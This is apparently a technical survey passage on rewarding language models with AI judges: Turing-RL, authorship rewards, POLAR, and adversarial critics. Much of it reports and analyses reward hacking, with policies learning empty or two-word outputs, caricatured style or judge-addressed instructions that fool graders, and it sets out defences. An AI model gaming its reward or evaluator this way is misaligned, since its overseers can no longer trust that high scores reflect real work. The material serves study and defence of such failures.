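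In one training example, a chatbot had explained rain and offered to say more about the water cycle. The person, who usually typed in lower case, wrote "is it safe to drink the rain". The policy wrote "What is the water cycle?" According to the judge, the policy's question followed the conversation slightly better, but it scored only 0.3 for style, against 1.0 for the person's. The totals were 2.0 for the policy and 2.8 for the person, so the rating was 3.

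Turing-RL is therefore close to a win reward in which "better" means "more like this person". The main difference is that Turing-RL limits how much the policy can gain by winning.

### The cap and the length penalty

Wang and colleagues convert the rating into a reward with

reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

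They capped the rating at 5 because a policy whose output looks far more human than a real person's reply has probably exploited the judge. They saw this kind of reward hacking in preliminary experiments. A policy imitating the basil forum's regular might, for instance, put "lol" in every sentence. With the cap, a caricature rated 7 gets the same reward as a reply rated 5.

The cap doesn't make "cannot tell" the best result, though. A 5 still earns more than a 4, so the policy gains by seeming slightly more like the person than the person does. (The formula's treatment of an exact match is a matter for a later section.)

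Training also includes a penalty for outputs much shorter or longer than the real reply. The penalty depends on the ratio of the output's length to the real reply's length:

- shortfall = (lower limit − ratio) / lower limit, or zero if the ratio is above the lower limit
- excess = (ratio − upper limit) / upper limit, or zero if the ratio is below the upper limit
- penalty = short weight × shortfall + long weight × excess, up to a maximum

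| | Reddit | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Range with no penalty | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Short weight | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Long weight | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maximum penalty | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Penalty at 40% of the real length | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Penalty at twice the real length | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are calculated from the formula. On Reddit, an output 40% as long as the real reply loses more than a full step on the rating scale. This makes Turing-RL partly an agreement reward, at least for length. A person might have written either one line or a whole paragraph, but the dataset contains only the one they wrote, and the reward penalizes the policy for writing the other.

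### Did people believe the imitations?

Wang and colleagues compared Turing-RL with two other rewards, starting from the same imitation-trained model each time. One was the agreement reward described earlier, in which the judge picks out one to three key points from the real reply, scores how well the output covers them, and lowers the score for unsupported or generic additions.

The other reward doesn't use a judge. The policy writes some reasoning, and the software measures how probable the real reply becomes after it:

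reward = log π(real reply | context, reasoning) / number of tokens in the real reply

This pays for reasoning that helps predict the exact words of one reply, so it depends even more on a single sample.

A different AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the trained models on people who had not appeared in training. Turing-RL received the highest ratings on both datasets, by a wide margin on chat. The agreement reward barely improved on imitation alone. Turing-RL also matched the agreement policy on similarity of content, so its human style did not come from ignoring what people said. GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter judge model were hardly more convincing than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, because they tended to write long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant's.

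These ratings favour Turing-RL, since the evaluation uses nearly the same question as its reward. Wang and colleagues therefore also recruited 360 people, who read a user's history and chose which of two replies they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's reply, based on 600 choices per entry.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
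| Agreement reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The margins of error are about 0.05. On chat, Turing-RL fooled people significantly more often than imitation or the agreement reward. On Reddit, it did better than imitation but no better than the agreement reward.

If the aim is to be indistinguishable, however, the ideal figure is 0.50 rather than the highest one. By that standard, the agreement policy was already on target for chat, and Turing-RL overshot, since people picked its model over the real person 57% of the time. This may be a mild version of the problem the cap was meant to prevent.

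A score of 0.50 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the imitations were perfect, that participants were guessing, or that some imitations were obvious and others too convincing. In most conditions, Claude was at least as accurate as the participants at identifying the real reply. Participants took longer to judge Reddit threads. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as support for broad trends only. The study supports Turing-RL over imitation on both datasets, but most of the evidence that Turing-RL is better than an agreement reward comes from AI judges.

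The chat-trained models were also tested on conversations with a task to complete, such as arranging a ride. Turing-RL averaged 3.86 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the agreement reward and 3.27 for imitation. More convincing models would also be better at impersonating real people, so Wang and colleagues recommend watermarks and detectors as safeguards.

### Fooling a stronger model

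The source can also be another model. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learns to write answers that the stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash will identify as its own. The judge sees the question and one output, and answers 1 if it thinks it wrote the output and 0 otherwise. For database queries, the judge instead decides whether it would plausibly have produced the output. The reference is implicit because the judge has to rely on whatever information it has about how it would answer.

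The reward is log p, where p is the probability the judge gives to the label 1 rather than 0. In a short pilot, the researchers also tried p itself, a yes/no verdict, and the difference between the two labels' raw scores. The logarithm gave the largest average gain, 13.3 points, and the yes/no verdict gave the smallest, 7.3. Each figure comes from a single run.

For the main experiment, they trained the policy with GRPO on 1,000 questions in each of four domains: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GSM8K (math), KodCode (programming) and Spider (database queries). They made two passes through the questions and ran everything three times. The training used no correct answers, and the judge never had to write any. The comparisons included supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own answers, an actor-only reward for correctness from the same judge, and a reward from an answer key or test program.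 The table gives average accuracy on new questions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | KodCode | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 47.9 |
| "Did you write this?" | 70.3 | 68.8 | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| "Is this correct?" | 71.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 | 40.6 |
| Imitating the judge's answers | 71.3 | 68.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| Answer key or tests | 69.0 | 71.9 | 47.0 | 59.0 |

The authorship reward raised accuracy by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points, and all twelve runs improved. It came within 3.1 points of the best method in each domain.

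The most informative comparison is with the correctness question, because the judge sees the same material either way. One of the three Spider runs with that question scored zero, after the policy began surrounding its queries with prose that the evaluation software rejects. The other two averaged 60.9. Without the failed run, the correctness question did better in all four domains, but by at most 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. So on questions that have right answers, asking about authorship worked about as well as asking about correctness.

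The answer key wasn't the best reward everywhere either. Two of its CommonsenseQA runs collapsed to four-token answers, which the next section discusses. It also gave all four outputs the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, depending on the domain, while the authorship reward did so in at most 1.1%.

### Why claiming authorship tracks correctness

The prompts for three of the domains instruct the judge not to assess which answers are better in general, but its verdicts still favoured correct answers. In one set of runs, when the policy had written both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones earned more on average for 71% of such questions on CommonsenseQA, 83% on GSM8K, 78% on KodCode and 90% on Spider. A capable model presumably recognizes a wrong answer as something it would be unlikely to write.

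The reward also gave some credit for partial success. In groups where all four KodCode programs failed, if one program passed more individual checks than another, it had the higher reward 62% of the time. A pass/fail test would give both zero.

To separate content from style, the researchers took 100 correct outputs in each domain and made each one wrong with a small change, such as replacing 796 with 797 or a plus sign with a minus. They also added a harmless label, such as "Candidate response", to both versions. The table shows the average change in log p.

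| Domain | Effect of making the answer wrong | Effect of adding the label |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| KodCode | 2.81 | 0.60 |
| Spider | 4.28 | 0.57 |

A difference of 1.25 in log p means the judge was about 3.5 times as likely to claim the correct version, and a difference of 4.28 means about 72 times as likely. In every domain, changing the answer had a larger effect than adding the label.

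This shows that the judge responds to content, but the test of style is weak because one fixed label changes an answer much less than rewriting it in another model's voice would. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the edits also left the explanation supporting the old answer, so the judge may have rejected the contradiction rather than the wrong answer. About a third of the Spider edits were crude rather than small, usually adding a command that made the query return nothing.

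The policy's ordinary outputs provide stronger support. The researchers measured 22 surface features, including length, formatting and hedging words. Adding these features to a statistical model with correctness already in it explained at most 5% more of the variation in the reward. Adding correctness to a model with the features already in it explained 14% to 20% more.

Even so, the reward could rise without the answers improving. Between the first and second pass through the training questions, the judge became more likely to claim the policy's outputs in all twelve runs, but accuracy on those questions fell in two of them, by up to 3.9 points. On Spider, the average probability that the judge claimed a wrong query rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49. Zhou found a stronger version of this effect with correctness judges, whose false positives also rose during training.

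### A judge that claims almost everything

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, asking it about each output ten times. If it claimed the output m times, the reward was

log((m + 1) / 12)

The added numbers prevent the software from taking the logarithm of zero. Each run needed 80,000 verdicts, and the researchers did only one run per domain.

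| Domain | Claimed at the start | Claimed at the end | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 78.8% | +13.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 88.0% | −22.7 |
| KodCode | 67.2% | 76.9% | +6.9 |
| Spider | 68.7% | 77.0% | +15.6 |

On GSM8K, GPT-5 Mini already claimed 85% of the policy's outputs before training, although only about 56% of the untrained policy's test answers were right, so the reward had little room to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The policy also began writing its final answers in LaTeX, a math typesetting notation that the evaluation software didn't accept. Some of the 22.7-point loss therefore reflects unreadable answers instead of worse arithmetic, but the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

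The policy can drift this way because the judge assesses the whole output and its question doesn't require a particular format. The failed Spider run shows that a question about correctness has the same weakness. Adding a simple format check to the reward would probably prevent the drift. A developer could also measure in advance how often the judge attributes its own outputs to itself, and how often it does the same with the policy's. A small gap between the two rates, or a policy rate already near 100%, would be a reason to choose another judge.

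### Putting a real answer beside the output

Turing's original imitation game gave the judge two players to compare. The researchers tried a version of this. One call to DeepSeek writes a reference answer, then a fresh call sees the reference and the policy's output and picks the one it is more likely to have written. They tested 400 pairs per domain, each in both orders. The table shows the average probability that the judge picked the policy's output as its own.

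| Position of the policy's output | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | KodCode | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.4% | 77.0% | 77.3% | 66.5% |
| Second | 9.5% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Average of both orders | 41.4% | 43.8% | 42.8% | 39.4% |

The judge mostly chose whichever text came first, regardless of who had written it. The same output scored 64 points higher on CommonsenseQA when it appeared first rather than second, 66 points higher on GSM8K, 69 on KodCode and 54 on Spider. The gap persisted whether both answers were right, both were wrong or only one was right.

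Random order would remove this bias on average, but it would leave a lot of noise in each GRPO group. Outputs shown first would get large positive advantages and the others negative ones, almost regardless of their content. Using the same order for the whole group helps, because a judge that always picks the first text then gives every output the same reward, so their advantages are all zero. The researchers designed a paired reward of this kind, with a trial beforehand to check that the position bias was small enough, but never used it to train a policy.

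These measurements apply to one judge and one prompt. Turing-RL's judge also compares texts in random order, but it scores each text on several criteria before choosing, which may reduce the bias. If it doesn't, every group in Turing-RL contains the same kind of noise.

### What one test implies about the other

The researchers also proved two results connecting the single-output test with the paired one. Both assume that each source is equally likely, that the order of a pair is random, and that separate calls to the judge share no memory.

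A judge that passes the single-output test can be turned into a paired judge that is at least as accurate. The paired judge looks only at the first text. If it classifies that text as its own, it picks the first text, and otherwise it picks the second. This choice is correct whenever it classifies the first text correctly. The first text is equally likely to be the judge's or the policy's, as in the single-output test, so a judge that is right 80% of the time on single outputs is also right 80% of the time on pairs.

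Converting in the other direction, from a paired judge to one that tests a single output, loses accuracy. The judge's model first writes a fresh answer. The judge then receives that answer and the tested output in random order and picks which is the model's own. If it picks the fresh answer, it has attributed the tested output to the policy, and otherwise to the judge's model.

When the policy wrote the output, this is an ordinary paired test. But when the judge's model wrote it, both texts come from the same source and the judge can only guess. If the paired judge is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the result is right with probability

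½ × (1/2 + ε) + ½ × 1/2 = 1/2 + ε/2

So a paired judge with 80% accuracy guarantees only 65% on single outputs, and each test also requires generating a new answer.

These statements are about judges built by conversion. A model asked directly to compare two texts may do worse than the theory allows, and DeepSeek apparently did. If the policy's outputs were comparable, the average probabilities reported for the two tests imply the following chances of a correct attribution.

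| Test | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | KodCode | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 59% | 56% | 64% | 66% |
| Pair, averaged over both orders | 59% | 56% | 57% | 61% |

Seeing a genuine sample of its own writing did not help DeepSeek in any domain. A developer who wanted a paired test would have done better to ask this judge about one text and ignore the other.

### Training a judge to recognize sources

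A general-purpose model may be bad at recognizing who wrote a text. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, POLAR, specifically for this task. POLAR reads a prompt, a reference and a candidate output, and scores how similar the sources of the reference and the candidate seem.

They first sampled outputs from many different language models. For each prompt, they took two outputs from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another model, B. The reward model learned by minimizing

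loss = −log σ(score(A₁, A₂) − score(A₁, B))

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as the pair from one source scores further above the mixed pair. This stage needs no human labels and no opinion about which model is better.

People then ranked three outputs for each prompt in a smaller dataset. The best served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best as more similar to the reference than the worst. After this stage, the score measures both an output's source and how close the output is to an answer that people liked.

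Dou and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version to train four policies with PPO. The table gives average scores over 20 benchmarks. The conventional reward model is the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, the best of those they tried.

| Policy | Before training | Imitating the references | Conventional reward model | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | not reported | 49.6 | 56.3 |
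| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

POLAR had an advantage over the conventional reward model because its training included references. To find out how much this mattered, Dou and colleagues trained more reward models for InternLM3-8B. The policy scored 59.7 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained without references or the source-recognition stage. Adding references raised the score to 60.8, and then adding source recognition raised it to 63.2. So source recognition contributed more than references alone. The pattern was the same with the smaller reward model.

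Better imitation of the source is only one possible explanation for these gains. An output that repeats a good reference's content would also score well under an agreement reward, and the benchmarks measure ability rather than resemblance to the source. POLAR is stronger evidence that training a model to recognize sources prepares it to be a reward model than that policies should aim to be indistinguishable from the reference.

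POLAR's reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can still learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains the judge, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic labels each answer "expert" or "policy" and receives a reward of 1 for a correct label. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO trains both, so each adapts to the other. Such a critic could in principle also learn to recognize a reply that the policy uses too often, which a fixed judge cannot do.

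If the policy became indistinguishable from the expert, the critic's labels would be random. Most groups would still contain both labels, and GRPO would treat those random differences as a training signal. The resulting updates would cancel out on average but add noise, so a developer would need to notice and stop training.

A critic can also earn its reward without evaluating the content of the answers. If the experts write shorter sentences than the policy, sentence length may be enough to tell them apart, and the policy then learns to write shorter sentences. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the critic's training examples to block this shortcut. The good examples include policy solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert, and the bad examples include expert solutions with errors deliberately added. Source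 and style no longer reveal the label, so evaluating the reasoning becomes more useful to the critic. But the label for a policy solution now depends on whether its final answer matches the expert's, so the critic can learn to approve flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

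## Why empty and very short outputs can earn reward

Some policies have earned high rewards without attempting the task, for example by outputting nothing or only a phrase that introduces a solution. GRPO can reinforce such an output even when its score is low, because the output only has to score higher than the policy's real attempts at the same prompt.

### How each design could pay for nothing

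All four designs have at least one weakness of this kind, but researchers have seen policies exploit only some of them.

| Design | How a degenerate or very thin output could earn reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-only reward, counting errors | An empty output contains no errors | Inferred |
| Actor-only reward, share of claims that are true | A few safe claims score better than a full answer | Observed in training |
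| Agreement reward | The judge accepts an output that contains no answer | Observed in training, though the cause is inferred |
| Win reward | The judge prefers silence to a harmful reference, or the software gives half marks for an unreadable verdict | Inferred |
| Indistinguishability reward | A short, generic reply gives the judge no sign of who wrote it | Inferred |

Suppose an actor-only judge starts from ten and subtracts a point for each mistake. Replies with one, two and three mistakes score 9, 8 and 7, while an empty reply scores 10 and gets the largest advantage in the group. Ikezogwo and colleagues' error-counting reward is safer because their image model always produces a picture, whereas a language model can return an empty reply.

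A rubric that gives credit for avoiding faults has a similar weakness. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, an empty reply to the basil question earns the 2 points for not recommending fertilizer, for a score of 2/12 = 0.17. Reply D, which did recommend it, earns 0. If every real attempt in a group resembled D, training would push the policy towards empty replies.

A win reward depends on the reference as well as the output. If the reference gives dangerous medical advice, a judge could reasonably prefer an empty reply. But rewarding the empty reply trains the policy to stay silent when it should have given good advice.

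The software also needs a rule for verdicts it can't read, and giving them half marks can reward outputs that confuse the judge. Suppose three honest outputs lose to a strong reference and earn 0, while a fourth confuses the judge into giving no usable verdict and earns 0.5. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, the fourth output's advantage is +1.73, the same as for an outright win. Counting unreadable verdicts as losses removes this incentive.

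An indistinguishability reward can favour very short replies because real people also write "ok" and "thanks". A judge that can't tell who wrote such a reply should give each source a probability of about one half. With the log p reward, the reply then earns log 0.5 = −0.69. A longer attempt that the judge gives a 20% chance of being genuine earns −1.61, so training would favour the short reply. Turing-RL's length penalty helps when the real person wrote a paragraph, but it doesn't penalise a one-word reply if the person also wrote one word.

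### Judges that accept a missing answer

The best-documented cases involve agreement rewards, even though the judge is given the right answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge comparing each output with a reference. They used REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, and sampled four outputs per question.

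During training, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, it wrote only the same two-word phrase, which introduced reasoning that never followed, and nearly all the other outputs were variations on that phrase. The judge passed about 90% of these outputs.

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten contentless responses. Each response replaced the whole answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The questions came from three math benchmarks and two more general ones. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted the response. The last column is for a single blank space on the MATH benchmark.

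| Judge | Average over all tests | Highest in any test | Blank response, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
| Omni-Judge (trained to check answers) | 14.3 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7 | 87.0 | 66.8 |
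| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 8.5 |

The researchers chose responses of a kind that tends to fool judges, so these figures don't estimate how often a judge would accept an arbitrary piece of empty text. But they do show that a low average can hide a serious weakness. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank on 57.7% of the MATH problems but on none of the questions in one general set. A developer who tested it only on that general set would have missed the problem.

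Asking the judge to reason first doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Blank outputs have also appeared in other training runs. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that these outputs made up 88% of the false positives from an unprotected judge.

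### What the judge may be grading instead

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more contentless responses than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, compare their own solution with the reference, and accept the response if the two agree, whatever the policy wrote. They sometimes saw Claude 4 do this.

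They tested the idea by removing the question from the judge's prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten contentless responses, on average.

| Questions | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (competition math) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

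The idea fits the math results well, but it doesn't explain why the judge still accepted half of the responses on NaturalReasoning. Lyu and colleagues provide more evidence that something else is also involved. Several of their judges weren't shown the question and were instructed to reject nonsensical answers, yet one of them, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, accepted a particular contentless response on 85% of problems. It couldn't have been solving the problems, because it hadn't seen them. It may have been evaluating the reference, since that was the only real answer in its prompt, but nobody has tested this directly.

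### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy can exploit only those it comes across. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the judge's acceptance rate with how often the policy produces each kind of output, which they call a pattern. The result is the pattern's exposure:

exposure = outputs per training step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

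A pattern's exposure is the number of rewards it would earn per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 outputs per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its outputs, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of outputs, so its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited only the first pattern.

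In every run, Lyu and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with integer answers. They used seven judges in turn to supply the reward, all with access to the reference. They tracked 14 output patterns, including strings of symbols, gibberish, bare claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the judge. To measure how often each judge accepted these patterns, they showed it an example of each one on 471 problems. To measure how often the policy produced them, they sampled 4,000 of its outputs.

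The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of its 174,760 outputs on the candidate problems. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of those answers with contentless responses. They had each pattern make up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples and rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern that was common in one policy was rare in another while the judge's acceptance rate stayed the same.

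Then they trained each policy with GRPO for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted outputs of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, gave its highest score to the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Measure | Correct predictions |
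|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate, so predicting it required both rates. Lyu and colleagues then did six more runs with two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the two rates would predict different patterns. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern correctly in all six runs, while the acceptance rate was wrong in four and the production rate in the other two.

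Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the delay. On the researchers' fitted curve, a pattern earning two rewards per step takes off after about 140 steps, and one earning four after about 70. In the main runs, patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took off.

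The acceptance rate is more useful for predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all, though exposure does slightly better. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the exploited one has the higher exposure about 97% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a much weaker predictor. In runs on hard problems with two closely related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three of its runs and the less accurate judge in only one of three.

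Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern becomes common. In six runs, some of them from the follow-up experiments, the policy later began exploiting another pattern that the judge accepted more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward is high, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage on average.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

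All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight.

A likely reason is that GRPO gives an accepted output a larger advantage when most of its group fails. If the judge accepts one output in a group of eight, that output's reward is 0.875 above the group mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, 0.354, gives an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts five of the eight, each accepted output gets only 0.72. These figures follow Lyu and colleagues' formula, which divides by seven when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by eight would raise the 2.47 to 2.65.

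Early in training, judges vulnerable to the patterns accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. So an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

Rejected exploits also matter, because they push the policy away from the pattern. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. Its average advantage is roughly

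(pattern's acceptance rate − average acceptance rate) / √(average acceptance rate × (1 − average acceptance rate))

If the judge accepts a pattern half the time, the pattern's average advantage is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +0.75 when the average acceptance rate is 20%, and (0.5 − 0.65) / 0.477 = −0.31 when it is 65%. With the same flaw in the judge, the pattern would become more common on hard problems and less common on easy ones.

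The hard and easy problems also came partly from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the arithmetic applies to any yes/no judge under GRPO. It also suggests that *DAPO*'s filter, which discards groups with identical rewards, would not prevent this. If every real attempt fails and the judge accepts one blank output, the group has mixed rewards, so the filter keeps it and training reinforces only the blank.

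### Planted patterns and natural ones

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only after planting the patterns. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In a separate check against a judge known to be vulnerable, the policy without planted patterns produced five outputs with no content in 76,800 and didn't learn to exploit them. Even if a judge had accepted every example that occurred naturally, the patterns' total exposure would have been below 0.03, about a seventieth of the lowest level at which exploitation occurred.

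The study shows which flaw a policy is likely to exploit once it already produces the pattern fairly often, but not how often ordinary training leads to exploitation. The policy was small, and the 12 main cases came from just three fine-tuned starting points.

The harmless control runs offer little reassurance, because Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without any deliberate planting. Their run used a larger policy with no instruction tuning, and a judge that accepted the policy's favourite phrase on at least two-thirds of questions in every benchmark. They don't report how often the untrained policy wrote the phrase, so nobody can calculate its exposure and check whether the two results agree.

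### Short outputs that are still right

Outputs can suddenly get shorter even when the policy hasn't fooled the judge. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, one set of runs used an answer key as the reward for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The prompt called for an explanation and a letter, but the reward depended only on the letter. In two of the three runs, the policy stopped explaining and gave four-token answers.

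| Run | What happened to the length | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | | 57.9% |
| First | Fell from 82 tokens to five or fewer by step 15 | 67.9% |
| Second | Collapsed, then recovered after step 1,400 | 68.9% |
| Third | Never collapsed | 70.3% |

The first run gained 10.0 points, compared with 12.4 for the third. The second run is less informative because its answers had grown longer again by the end. With one run of each kind, the 2.4-point difference could also be random.

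A graph of output length would look much the same here as in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, but these short outputs contained answers, most of them correct. A developer who sees output length collapse should therefore check a sample of outputs for correctness before deciding that the policy is hacking the reward.

The brevity still caused problems. Four short answers to the same question nearly always agreed, so 87% to 98% of the first run's groups had identical rewards and provided no training signal. The short answers also left out the explanation a user might have wanted, which the answer key didn't measure.

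### When accuracy rewards saying little

An answer can be true but leave out most of what the user wanted. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in long answers to factual questions. Its software splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, and uses a language model to check each claim. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are correct.

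Rewarding precision favours cautious answers. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 100%, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 90%, even though most users would prefer the longer answer. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained for factuality alone learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In their comparison of reward components, however, training on precision alone increased the amount of detail, though the policy won only 43.5% of comparisons with the starting model.

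The exact formula may have made a difference. Chen and colleagues calculate precision as F / (T + 1), where F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero.

| Answer | F / T | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No claims | undefined | 0 |
| 1 claim, correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50 claims, 45 correct | 0.90 | 0.88 |

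The extra 1 removes most of the benefit of making a single safe claim, but nine safe claims still score slightly higher than the much fuller answer.

Their complete reward adds two terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win

The second term grows with the number of correct claims, but more and more slowly. The win term is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight these two terms. An output without the required format gets a reward of −1 instead.

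The win term is meant to discourage the padding that a reward for accurate detail encourages. When asked about a particular immigration lawyer, an early policy wrote that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Training with all three terms reduced the share of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks. Answers contained 23% more correct facts, and the judge preferred them to the starting model's answers more than half the time.

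This reward discourages answers that say too little, but it scores an honest "I don't know" too low. An answer with no claims gets zero on the first two terms, the same as an answer with ten false claims. If one of those ten claims is true, that answer scores higher than "I don't know", so the policy does better by guessing unless the judge's preference makes up the difference.

### Defences and what they miss

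The easiest defence is a rule that rejects certain outputs before they reach the judge, but blocking known patterns one at a time works poorly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked, and the policy exploited another pattern in all four. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million words and sentences for ones similar to the exploits they already knew. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

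Requiring outputs to contain something is a stronger defense than blocking particular patterns. None of the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' study included a final answer in the box that math prompts usually ask for, so a rule requiring a filled box would have stopped all of them, at least until the policy learned to put the same text inside the box. Such a rule also rejects some correct answers. Lyu and colleagues' own answer checker required the box, and a manual check of 200 outputs found five that it had wrongly rejected, all correct answers without a box.

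The penalty for breaking the rule also matters. If a blank output earns 0 and every real attempt in the group also fails and earns 0, the policy learns nothing from that group. Chen and colleagues score a malformed output −1, lower than a failed attempt, so training still pushes the policy away from it.

Length limits are another simple defence. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their method on pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than about 10%. The more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter, so without the limit the policy would have learned to write less. But a length limit can't identify empty answers. Su's judge wrongly rewarded the policy's long, neatly formatted answers, and a minimum length would have penalized the correct four-token answers on CommonsenseQA.

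Another approach is to train the judge on examples of outputs that don't answer the question. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 judging examples, then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in these examples. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

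| Training | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest in any test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 contentless ones | 0.1% | 2.9% |

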